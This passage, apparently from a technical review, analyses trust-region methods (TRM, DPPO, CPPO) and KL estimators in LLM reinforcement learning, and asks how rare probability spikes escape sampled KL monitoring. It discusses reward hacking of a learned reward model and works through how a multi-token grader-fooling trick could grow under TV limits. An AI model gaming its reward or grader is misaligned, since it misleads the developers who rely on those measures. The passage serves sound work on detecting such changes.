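This helps when most tokens change much less than the worst one. Li and colleagues take D = 0.01, which lowers the bound to 8.2, although a largest token KL of 10⁻⁴ would allow D to be as high as 0.41. Using TV directly can help further, because Pinsker's inequality is loose when a change affects only a few tokens. With a largest token TV of 0.005 and a whole-response TV of 0.05, the bound is 4 × 4,096 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 4.1, the best value in the paper's table.

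For rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of 4.1 is still vacuous, although Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-vacuous. The surrogate gain would have to exceed 4.1 before the bound certified any improvement. In the same example, the whole-response TV already limits the change in average reward to 0.05 in either direction. The Pinsker-Marginal bound could certify a gain of one percentage point only if the largest token KL were below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The new bounds do grow more slowly with response length, as T^(3/2) or T instead of T².

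### Sequence KL and the largest token KL

All the bounds in that family use the largest token divergence in any context. A developer who only tracks the KL of whole responses can't recover it. Proposition 3.10 in the paper states that no function f guarantees

largest token KL ≤ f(sequence KL)

for every pair of policies.

To prove it, let two policies agree everywhere except in one context, which the rollout policy reaches with probability p. If the token KL there is K, the sequence KL is pK by the chain rule. Now fix the sequence KL at any positive value s and set p = s/K. As K grows, the context becomes rarer, the sequence KL stays at s, and the largest token KL grows without limit. No finite f(s) can cover all these cases. (The paper keeps K at 1 and lets p shrink. On its own, that only rules out functions that go to zero along with the sequence KL, since the constant function f = 1 would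 survive it.)

This has the same structure as the rare spike, with a rare context in place of a rare response. A sequence KL of 0.0128 could come from a token KL of 12.8 in a context that occurs once in 1,000 responses, or from a token KL of 128 in a context that occurs once in 10,000.

Li and colleagues conclude that controlling the average is "provably insufficient", which is right if the aim is to limit the largest token KL. The surrogate's error, however, can be bounded without limiting that maximum. Qi and colleagues prove that the error is at most four times the sum of the average token TVs. Applying Pinsker's inequality in each context, and then Jensen's inequality to the square roots, gives the bound 4√(T · D/2), which depends only on the length T and the sequence KL D. At T = 4,096 and D = 0.01 the bound is 18, which is no more useful in practice than 8.2, but it shows that a small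 average divergence controls the error to some extent.

### Masking whole responses

Trust Region Masking, proposed by Li and colleagues, removes responses from the update when their token-level KL is too large. The inference program stores its full next-token distributions, so the training program can compute the exact KL at every position. TRM-Max removes a response if its largest token KL exceeds a threshold, while TRM-Avg applies a threshold to the average over the response. The method still divides the remaining gradients by the original batch size, so a removed response contributes zero.

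They reject the whole response because removing one token from the loss doesn't bring the two policies any closer together. They acknowledge in a remark that the same objection applies to removing a response. Their guarantee needs the KL to be below the threshold in every context that the policies can reach. If any context fails this condition, the bound doesn't apply, and even a tiny rejection rate doesn't make it approximately true, because the rejected responses may have very large ratios. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70 per cent as a diagnostic, but the mask removes nothing when the condition holds, so any rejected response shows that it has failed.

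They also prove a guarantee that does not require that condition. It subtracts the rejection rate, the whole-response TV and an error term for the accepted responses from the surrogate gain. If a run rejects 5 per cent of responses, its surrogate gain must therefore exceed five percentage points for this result to guarantee any improvement.

The mask can keep a few extreme ratios from dominating an update. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With PPO's usual clipping of token ratios, the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew and the test score fell. TRM-Max with a threshold of 0.05 and TRM-Avg with a threshold of 0.001 both kept the gap bounded while the score improved. With its threshold doubled, each mask failed when used alone, but the two worked when combined. The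 paper reports these results as curves rather than final scores.

A threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the theoretical example. For a 4,096-token response, it would make the Pinsker-Marginal bound about 2,600, so the theorem can't explain the stable training. Removing noisy gradients is a more plausible explanation, which Li and colleagues also give.

TRM-Max is biased against long responses. If each token independently exceeds the threshold with probability 0.0001, the mask accepts 90 per cent of 1,000-token responses, 66 per cent of 4,096-token responses and 19 per cent of 16,384-token responses. Hard problems often need long chains of reasoning, so the mask may remove the examples that matter most. Li and colleagues suggest variants that average |ρ − 1| over the response, which largely removes the dependence on length.

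### PPO clipping as a one-sample estimate

PPO, introduced in 2017 as an alternative to TRPO that requires less computation, limits the probability ratio ρ of each sampled token. In language-model training, the advantage is often a response's reward minus the average reward for its group. If the advantage is positive, PPO stops raising a token's probability once ρ exceeds an upper limit, such as 1.28. If the advantage is negative, PPO stops lowering the probability once ρ falls below a lower limit, such as 0.8.

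Qi and colleagues connect PPO's clipping rule to TV, which is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens sampled from the rollout policy. PPO uses |ρ − 1| for only the sampled token, so its test is a single-sample estimate of TV, apart from the factor of one half. Whether an update passes therefore depends heavily on how likely that token was under the rollout policy.

They compare two changes. A rare token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, and a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Each divergence is a sum over tokens, so one can work out what each change contributes, with w log w − w + 1 as the function for KL:

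| Contribution | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio ρ | 100 | 0.81 |
| TV | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| KL from policy to rollout policy | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| KL from rollout policy to policy | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| χ² | 0.98 | 0.036 |

PPO blocks a further rise in the rare token's probability because its ratio is far above 1.28, but lets the common token's probability fall because its ratio is still above 0.8. Under TV, the common token's change is the larger one, contributing 19 times as much as the rare token's. Under χ², the rare token contributes 27 times as much, which is consistent with PPO's clipping. The two directions of KL give different answers about which change is larger. The updates a trust region blocks therefore depend on which divergence it uses and, for KL, on the direction.

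### Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization

Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces PPO's test with one based on an estimate of the divergence. It blocks an update only if the update would move the token's ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence between the two next-token distributions exceeds a threshold.

Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, which two approximations avoid. The binary one merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single category, which reduces TV to the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The other keeps the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and merges the rest. Merging tokens cannot increase the divergence (the data processing inequality), so both approximations give lower bounds on the true value. The binary one can miss a large fall in a common token's probability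 when the sampled token is rare. Even so, the two performed about equally well in training.

The binary TVs for the two changes above are 0.0099 and 0.19. A threshold of 0.15 lets the rare token rise further and stops the common token from falling. But most of the large experiments with TV used a threshold of 0.2, which would allow both changes.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent accuracy in training. Methods with no trust region collapsed, even with a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to 100 per cent. Training also collapsed when the team measured distance from a recomputed version of the old policy instead of from the rollout policy. Skipping that recomputation also reduces training computation by about a quarter.

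They then looked for the updates that cause the collapse. Starting from an unstable method with no mask, they blocked only updates on below-average responses in which the token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5 per cent of the total, stabilised training, but a limit of 0.8 did not. This is strong evidence that large falls in the probability of common tokens do damage, and PPO's ratio test can be slow to detect them. We can't infer much from it about the effect of making rare tokens common.

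PPO and DPPO both allow the update when a below-average response contains a token with a very large ratio, because lowering the token's probability moves the policy back towards the rollout policy. Qi and colleagues consider this desirable. Li and colleagues object that the large ratio may be numerical noise, in which case it multiplies the gradient and produces a huge update in a meaningless direction. In their large experiments, Qi and colleagues cap the ratio's weight in the gradient at 5, which limits the size of such updates but does not resolve the disagreement.

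In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with PPO-style clipping and reached higher scores. Qi and colleagues also tested it with a learned reward model. After 150 steps, their DPPO model had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, compared with 77.1 per cent for GRPO and 59.4 per cent for the initial model. By step 450, the average learned reward had risen from 51 to 70 for DPPO and from 37 to 45 for GRPO, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues call reward hacking. A better trust region let the policy optimise the learned reward more efficiently, including where that reward was wrong.

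### Rare tokens as exploration or as the start of a spike

The case for letting rare tokens become more probable rests mainly on an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the rollout policy, and the model learned substantially faster. In a similar run, the tokens that clipping affected most included many numbers and mathematical symbols, as well as words that organise an argument, such as "Wait", "Next", "Thus" and "Since". A model that has to learn to check its work must be able to use tokens like "Wait" more often.

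The detailed results support that argument less well. Removing only the upper limit, which stops rare tokens from becoming more likely, kept the model's output varied but did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but performance later dropped as the output lost its variety. Removing both worked best. So letting rare tokens become more likely seems to help mostly by offsetting the loss of variety, and much of the speed comes from letting them become even rarer.

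A limit on TV still allows a rare token to become far more likely, even though this greatly increases χ². With a binary TV threshold of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.0001 to 0.2 before DPPO blocks further increases. Its ratio is then 2,000 and its contribution to χ² is 400. These ratios multiply across tokens. Suppose a trick for fooling the grader takes five tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 in its context. Raising each probability to 0.10 changes each binary TV by only 0.09, but makes the whole trick 100,000 times more likely, from one in ten billion to one in 100,000. If each token's ratio were capped at 1.28, the trick would become at most 3.4 times more likely.

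Training would hardly ever sample the whole trick at those starting probabilities, so a jump like this would require the same tokens to have earned a reward in similar contexts. The example shows what the rule permits, and a typical run may not make such a jump. PPO's clipping also isn't a hard cap on the ratio, since updates to other tokens can push it past the limit.

Developers can't use any divergence to distinguish a useful "Wait" from the first word of an exploit, because both are rare tokens that become more common after a reward. The better measure depends on the purpose of the limit. A developer could use TV for a trust region, which has to keep the surrogate accurate, because TV controls the surrogate's error when rewards are bounded. TV is poor at keeping new behaviour rare, so for a reference budget the developer could use a penalty that includes χ².

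### Limits that vary with position

PPO and DPPO apply the same threshold to every token. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that early tokens need a stricter threshold. The derivation of the classical bound multiplies a change at token t by T − t, the number of tokens that follow, because they all depend on token t. This multiplier shrinks with each token and reaches zero at the last.

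Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO) keeps DPPO's estimate of TV but changes the limit on each token's TV in two ways. The limit rises steadily over the response, from 0.15 at the first token to 0.19 at the last in a typical setting. It also shrinks for the next token when the running average of the token TVs so far exceeds a threshold, such as 0.015. For example, if the first 100 tokens have an average TV of 0.016, the next token's limit falls from 0.15 to about 0.05.

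With these settings, the worst-case bound on the surrogate's error is an eighth of the bound for a uniform threshold of 0.15, or about 94,000 instead of 755,000 for 4,096 tokens. Both numbers are too large to be informative for a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that the limits hold at every token, which masking the gradient doesn't ensure. The theory therefore gives a reason to treat early tokens differently, but it doesn't guarantee a small error in practice.

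Mao and colleagues compared the methods on four Qwen3 models. The table shows percentage scores averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME problems:

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| TRM-Max | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM-Avg | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

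Each score comes from the method's best checkpoint on these same problems, which inflates every score and makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret. CPPO's lead over DPPO is largest on the 30-billion-parameter model, at 5.6 points. That model was also allowed the longest responses, about 16,000 tokens, and the argument about early tokens should matter most for long responses. On the first 1.7-billion-parameter model, each of the two changes improved on DPPO by itself. Assigning the same thresholds to random positions worked less well than assigning them in the proper order, so the benefit doesn't come only from varying the thresholds.

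For the base models, Mao and colleagues set the limit on the running average separately for each response, from the 90th percentile of that response's own token TVs and within a fixed range. They did this because a stricter limit would have blocked too much exploration early in training. A response that has moved further can therefore get a higher limit, up to twice the minimum, which weakens the constraint where the policy has changed most.

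The results for Trust Region Masking don't fit the emphasis on the largest token divergence. TRM-Max controls that quantity directly, yet it did worse than TRM-Avg on all four models and much worse than plain GRPO on the largest model. Its bias against long responses may be the reason, since that model's responses could run to 16,000 tokens. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

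## What a KL estimate from samples can miss

The KL in a training log is an average over a few hundred or a few thousand responses sampled from the policy. If most of the true KL comes from a response that the policy gives once in 1,000 samples, a batch of that size can easily miss that response.

### Three estimators of KL

In a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out estimators that many training libraries now use. Each one takes a response from the policy, computes its ratio w and returns a number to average:

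k1 = log w

k2 = ½ · (log w)²

k3 = 1/w − 1 + log w

k1 is unbiased because its average is the KL by definition, but single values can be negative or far larger than the KL. k2 is never negative and usually varies less, but its average is not exactly the KL. k3 adds 1/w − 1 to k1 and is never negative. It is also unbiased, because 1/w averages 1 under the policy. The added term tends to be low when log w is high, so part of the random error cancels.

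How well this works depends on the policy:

| | Broad shift: average | Standard deviation | Rare spike: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0129 | 0.159 | 0.0128 | 0.44 |
| k2 | 0.0128 | 0.002 | 0.0954 | 3.0 |
| k3 | 0.0129 | 0.003 | 0.0128 | 0.41 |

For the broad shift, k3 is much more precise than k1. With 256 responses, k1 has a standard error of 0.010, almost as large as the KL, and about one estimate in ten is negative, while k3 has a standard error of 0.0002. For the rare spike, k3 hardly helps, because 1/w is nearly zero there and the correction only lowers a value of 13.8 to 12.8. k2 is on average seven times too high for the spike because it squares the 13.8.

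k3 can also be much worse than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and compared estimators on 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. Using one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The variance of k3 explodes when the policy has almost stopped giving responses that the reference still gives, in this case negative reviews, because 1/w is then enormous. A spike has the opposite problem, a very large w, so an erratic k3 is not a sign of one.

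Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of k3 to numerical instability, but undersampling might also explain it. The gap between 6.28 and 6.76 implies that 1/w averaged about 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. This would happen if the samples missed responses that together make up about half of the reference model's probability.

Their k3 uses the ratio of the whole response. Training code usually computes k3 for each token and sums the results, which gives a much less variable estimate when every token ratio is near 1. In the earlier example of 4,096 small token changes, with a KL of 2.05, the standard deviation for one response is 2.0 with k1, 7.4 with k3 on the whole response and 0.0013 with k3 summed over tokens. That example is a best case, since every token has the same KL.

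All of this assumes that the samples come from the policy itself. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that the result estimates neither direction of KL if the tokens come from any other source. A rollout policy that is a few updates old is such a source. Weighting its responses by ρ corrects the average but, as with rewards, makes it noisier.

### The gradient each estimator gives

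A KL estimator can be correct on average and still have a gradient that moves the policy in the wrong direction. Let s be the gradient of log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The gradient of KL is the policy's average of s · log w.

Code can use an estimator in two ways. As a loss, automatic differentiation takes the derivative of the estimator on the sampled responses. This leaves out part of the gradient, because changing the policy also changes which responses it produces. As a reward penalty, the code treats the estimator as a plain number and subtracts it from the reward, so its contribution is the average of s times that number. If a response counts as one choice, minimising each version follows, on average, the gradient of:

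| | As a loss | As a reward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | nothing (the average gradient is zero) | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| k2 | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | average of k2, minus KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| k3 | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

Tang and Munos (2025) derive the loss column in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The oddest entry is k2, which is a biased estimator of the KL, but its derivative, s · log w, averages to exactly the KL gradient. The derivative of k1 is just s, which averages to zero. The derivative of k3 is s · (1 − 1/w), which averages to the gradient of the forward KL. That gradient comes entirely from the optional term that Schulman added to reduce variance.

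Many versions of GRPO use k3 as a loss. Tang and Munos call this a bug and show that it leads to a different optimal policy, with w = β/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The difference can be very large for a rare exploit. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Suppose also that the reference gives the rewarded response with probability 10⁻²⁰ and that β is 0.04. The optimal policy gives that response with probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the intended penalty, but 96 per cent of the time under the forward KL. Making the response even rarer under the reference would not change the 96 per cent figure. As before, these figures show only what the penalty would allow.

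*A Comedy of Estimators* tests k1 and k3 in both positions, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1:

- **k1 as a loss** should act like no penalty at all, plus noise. Qwen was unstable at the two largest values of β and Llama at all but one. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β.
- **k3 as a reward penalty** led to partial or complete collapse at every β. In the table above, this penalty lowers one direction of KL while raising the other, which may be part of the reason.
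- **k3 as a loss** trained stably, but did worse than k1 as a reward penalty.
- **k1 as a reward penalty** gave the best results of the four. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6 per cent higher than with k3 as a loss on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college science questions, in relative terms. For Llama the gains were 16 and 4 per cent.

The same ranking held when the samples came from a policy up to ten updates old, where training without any penalty was unstable. But the two stable versions were compared at equal β, though they penalise different divergences. A larger β lowered scores in both, so some of the gap may come from one penalty being stricter than the other.

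For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Tang and Munos found that using k3 as a loss gave about the same curve of training reward against KL as the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy had not moved far enough for the two directions of KL to differ. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL while k3 as a loss made little progress. They also found that a loss computed token by token gives at best part of the gradient, because it ignores how an early token changes the contexts that follow. Including that effect reduced the KL faster.

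### The rare spike in 256 responses

Even a correct gradient uses only the responses in the batch. The table shows each estimator's value on 256 responses from the policy with the rare spike, depending on how many times the spike appears. This policy gives one particular odd response with probability 0.001 and otherwise copies the reference. The last row is the estimate of χ², which is the average of w minus 1.

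| | No spike (77%) | One spike (20%) | Two spikes (2.5%) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.001 | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.0128 |
| k3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.0128 |
| χ² | −0.001 | 3,900 | 7,800 | 1,000 |

The estimate is never close to the true KL, since it is usually practically zero and otherwise at least four times too high. When the spike is absent, all 256 values are identical, so the calculated standard error is zero and doesn't reveal the problem. A careful reader might notice that k1 is then negative, which a KL can't be, but the k3 value looks like that of a policy that has hardly moved.

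Larger samples help, but slowly. A developer needs about 3,000 responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the spike at least once. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL takes about 116,000 responses with k1, or 100,000 with k3.

In this example the estimates of KL and χ² fail together, because both depend on whether the spike appears in the sample. In general χ² is harder to estimate, since behaviour too rare to appear in any realistic sample can make up nearly all of it. If the policy had a second odd response, with a probability of one in a million under the policy and 10⁻²⁰ under the reference, the KL would rise by only 0.00003, while χ² would go from 1,000 to 100 million. A sample of 100,000 responses would then give a decent estimate of the KL, but it would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the second response, which accounts for all but a hundred-thousandth of the χ².

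The problem can occur without a spike. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that large values dominate the variance of a sampled divergence, because each outcome contributes its probability times the square of its value. That value grows with w for χ², but only with log w for KL. In the example of 4,096 small token changes, an estimate from 256 responses has a standard error of 6 per cent for the KL of the whole response and 48 per cent for its χ².

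Sampling from the reference model doesn't help, because the chance that 256 samples include the spike is about one in four million. The developer would see a ratio of 0.999 every time and estimate χ² at one millionth instead of 1,000. It would take around a billion responses to see the spike once. Reference samples do give a good estimate of the forward KL, but the forward KL is small even with the spike.

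### Averaging over tokens and over prompts

Even an exact KL can hide a large deviation, because the reported number is usually also an average over tokens or prompts.

Dividing by length makes a rare change look smaller. If a 4,096-token response contains a single token that has become a million times more likely, the response's log-ratio is 13.8, but its average per token is 0.0034. The spike's KL of 0.0128 nats, which is an average over all the policy's responses, would become 0.000003 nats per token. Summing over tokens avoids the division but doesn't show where the change is. Li and colleagues proved that the KL of whole responses places no limit on the largest token KL.

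A KL estimate can miss a large change confined to one prompt. Suppose the policy matches the reference on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and has a KL of 100 nats on the last one. The average is 0.01 nats, less than for the broad shift. Yet with a KL of 100 nats, the policy could always answer that prompt in a way that the reference would only once in 10⁴³ attempts. An evaluation on 512 random prompts would miss that prompt 95 per cent of the time. Sampling more responses to the same 512 prompts would not help, and neither would a perfect estimator. If the prompt is outside the set the developer samples from, no number of samples will reveal the change.

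Amini and colleagues note that it is standard to report the average KL estimate over a set of prompts. In their experiment, the estimates were much more reliable for some prompts than for others, and the k3 estimator was least reliable when the prompt was neutral or pushed the model towards a negative review.

### How training changes individual tokens

Measurements show that training can change token probabilities very unevenly. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on verifiable rewards. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser upper clip, and the other, SimpleRL, used a more restrictive recipe. The team compared the next-token distributions before and after training at every position in the trained models' solutions to AIME problems.

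The team measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. Training the model to imitate written examples changed far more positions. The changes from reinforcement learning were largest on average near the beginning of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again at the end. Individual responses also had large changes scattered throughout.

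If 2 per cent of the tokens account for nearly all the change, the average over all tokens is about 50 times smaller than the average over that 2 per cent.

To test whether these few positions matter, the team generated text with one model and used the other model's token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the table, swaps are the replacements that changed the token, and accuracy is in per cent.

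| Problems and training | Trained tokens put into the original model's text: swaps | Accuracy | Original tokens put into the trained model's text: swaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → under 4 |
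| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0 → over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0 → under 4.5 |

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. If two models agree on nearly every token, copying one model's choices where they disagree must produce output close to that model's. The experiment also shows how few choices need to be copied. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so no single token was decisive. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

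Sparse change is therefore not in itself harmful. In these models it accounts for the intended improvement in mathematics. But a harmful behaviour could have the same pattern, so counting the changed tokens would not show whether a change is harmful.

The study also provides little information about rare, very large ratios. Where the models differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and 90 per cent for SimpleRL, so most of the changes promoted tokens that were already plausible. But the study measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2. Raising a token's probability to one half gives 0.19 if it started at one in 100 and 0.22 if it started at one in a billion. Raising it from one in a billion to one in 1,000, as in the rare spike, gives 0.0003,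 which would count as no change. The team chose this measure partly because it keeps extreme values from dominating the averages. That is reasonable for their question, but it removes the information a developer would need to find a spike.

### What to report besides the mean

The most direct improvement is to calculate part of the KL exactly. The models' full next-token distributions are available at each position of a sampled response, so one can sum over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased and never negative, and that its variance never exceeds that of k1. In their GPT-2 experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. They also trained 18 models with each version of the gradient, and 76 per cent of the models with the best tradeoffs between reward and KL used the exact sums.

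The extra arithmetic is small, because generating a token already involves calculating a score for the whole vocabulary. Memory is a bigger problem. With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary and two bytes per number, one model's distributions for a 4,096-token response take about 1.2 gigabytes. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a version that needs less memory, which sums exactly over k tokens, usually the most likely ones, and samples one token from the rest (the tail) to estimate the tail's contribution. It works for any f-divergence. If the k tokens hold 99 per cent of the policy's probability and a spike token in the tail holds 0.1 per cent, sampling the tail in proportion to the policy's probabilities picks the spike token one time in ten, compared with one in 1,000 when sampling from the whole vocabulary.

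Whether exact sums include the rare spike depends on which token of the odd response has become more likely. If it is the first token, the sum at the first position includes the change in every response, and a single sample gives the correct KL. But if both models choose the first token once in 1,000 times and only the second has become a million times more likely, the sum includes the change only when the policy samples that first token. In that case, 77 per cent of batches of 256 responses do not include that token.

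Reporting the largest log-ratio requires no extra measurements, because k1 already uses the log-ratio of each response. A single spike among 256 responses raises the mean to 0.05, which could pass for noise, while a maximum of 13.8 is hard to overlook. The maximum over twelve such batches would reveal the spike 95 per cent of the time. Upper quantiles are steadier than the maximum, but the 99th percentile generally misses anything that happens in fewer than 1 per cent of responses.

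Large ratios need interpretation, too. In the example of 4,096 small token changes, the largest log-ratio among 256 responses would typically be about 8 even if none of them were unusual, so any alarm threshold has to account for response length. For single tokens, a large ratio can come from a tiny change in the probability of an improbable token, as Qi and colleagues and *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) both point out. A maximum over the whole vocabulary would mostly pick out tokens that the policy almost never writes, so a maximum over sampled tokens is more useful. It should be used alongside the maximum over whole responses, which can catch a trick made up of several moderately unusual tokens.

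A count of large ratios can even support a guarantee. If none of n independent responses has a ratio above 1,000, the policy's probability of giving such a response is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. That probability is an upper bound on Sason's E_γ at γ = 1,000, so every event satisfies

p ≤ 1,000q + 3/n

The bound 3/n is 0.012 with 256 responses and 0.0001 with 30,000. For an event with probability one in a billion under the reference model, the second bound is ten times tighter than the one implied by a KL of exactly 0.0129. The guarantee holds for one fixed policy, on average over the prompts from which the developer samples. Samples alone can't give a comparable guarantee for χ², because a response too rare to appear in them can make χ² arbitrarily large.

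Computing KL separately for each prompt would expose the case where KL is 100 nats on one prompt in 10,000. One response per prompt would be enough, since the log-ratio on the affected prompt would be around 100. Finding a rare spike among the responses to a single prompt takes thousands of responses to that prompt alone.

A developer could also search for responses with high ratios instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. Both models assign a probability to any text, so a search can use the log-ratio as the score to increase, much as Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs that a reward model overrates. A simple version chooses each token with probability proportional to π · w instead of π. If the rare spike starts with its unusual token, this procedure picks that token 99.9 per cent of the time. But it is no better than ordinary sampling at reaching a rare context where the ratios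 become large only later.

Search requires many evaluations of both models and produces many false alarms, such as nonsense strings that have a huge ratio but that the policy would never write in practice. The developer still has to estimate how often the policy gives the kind of response the search finds. A search that finds no large ratio is only weak evidence that none exists, because the highest ratio it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum.
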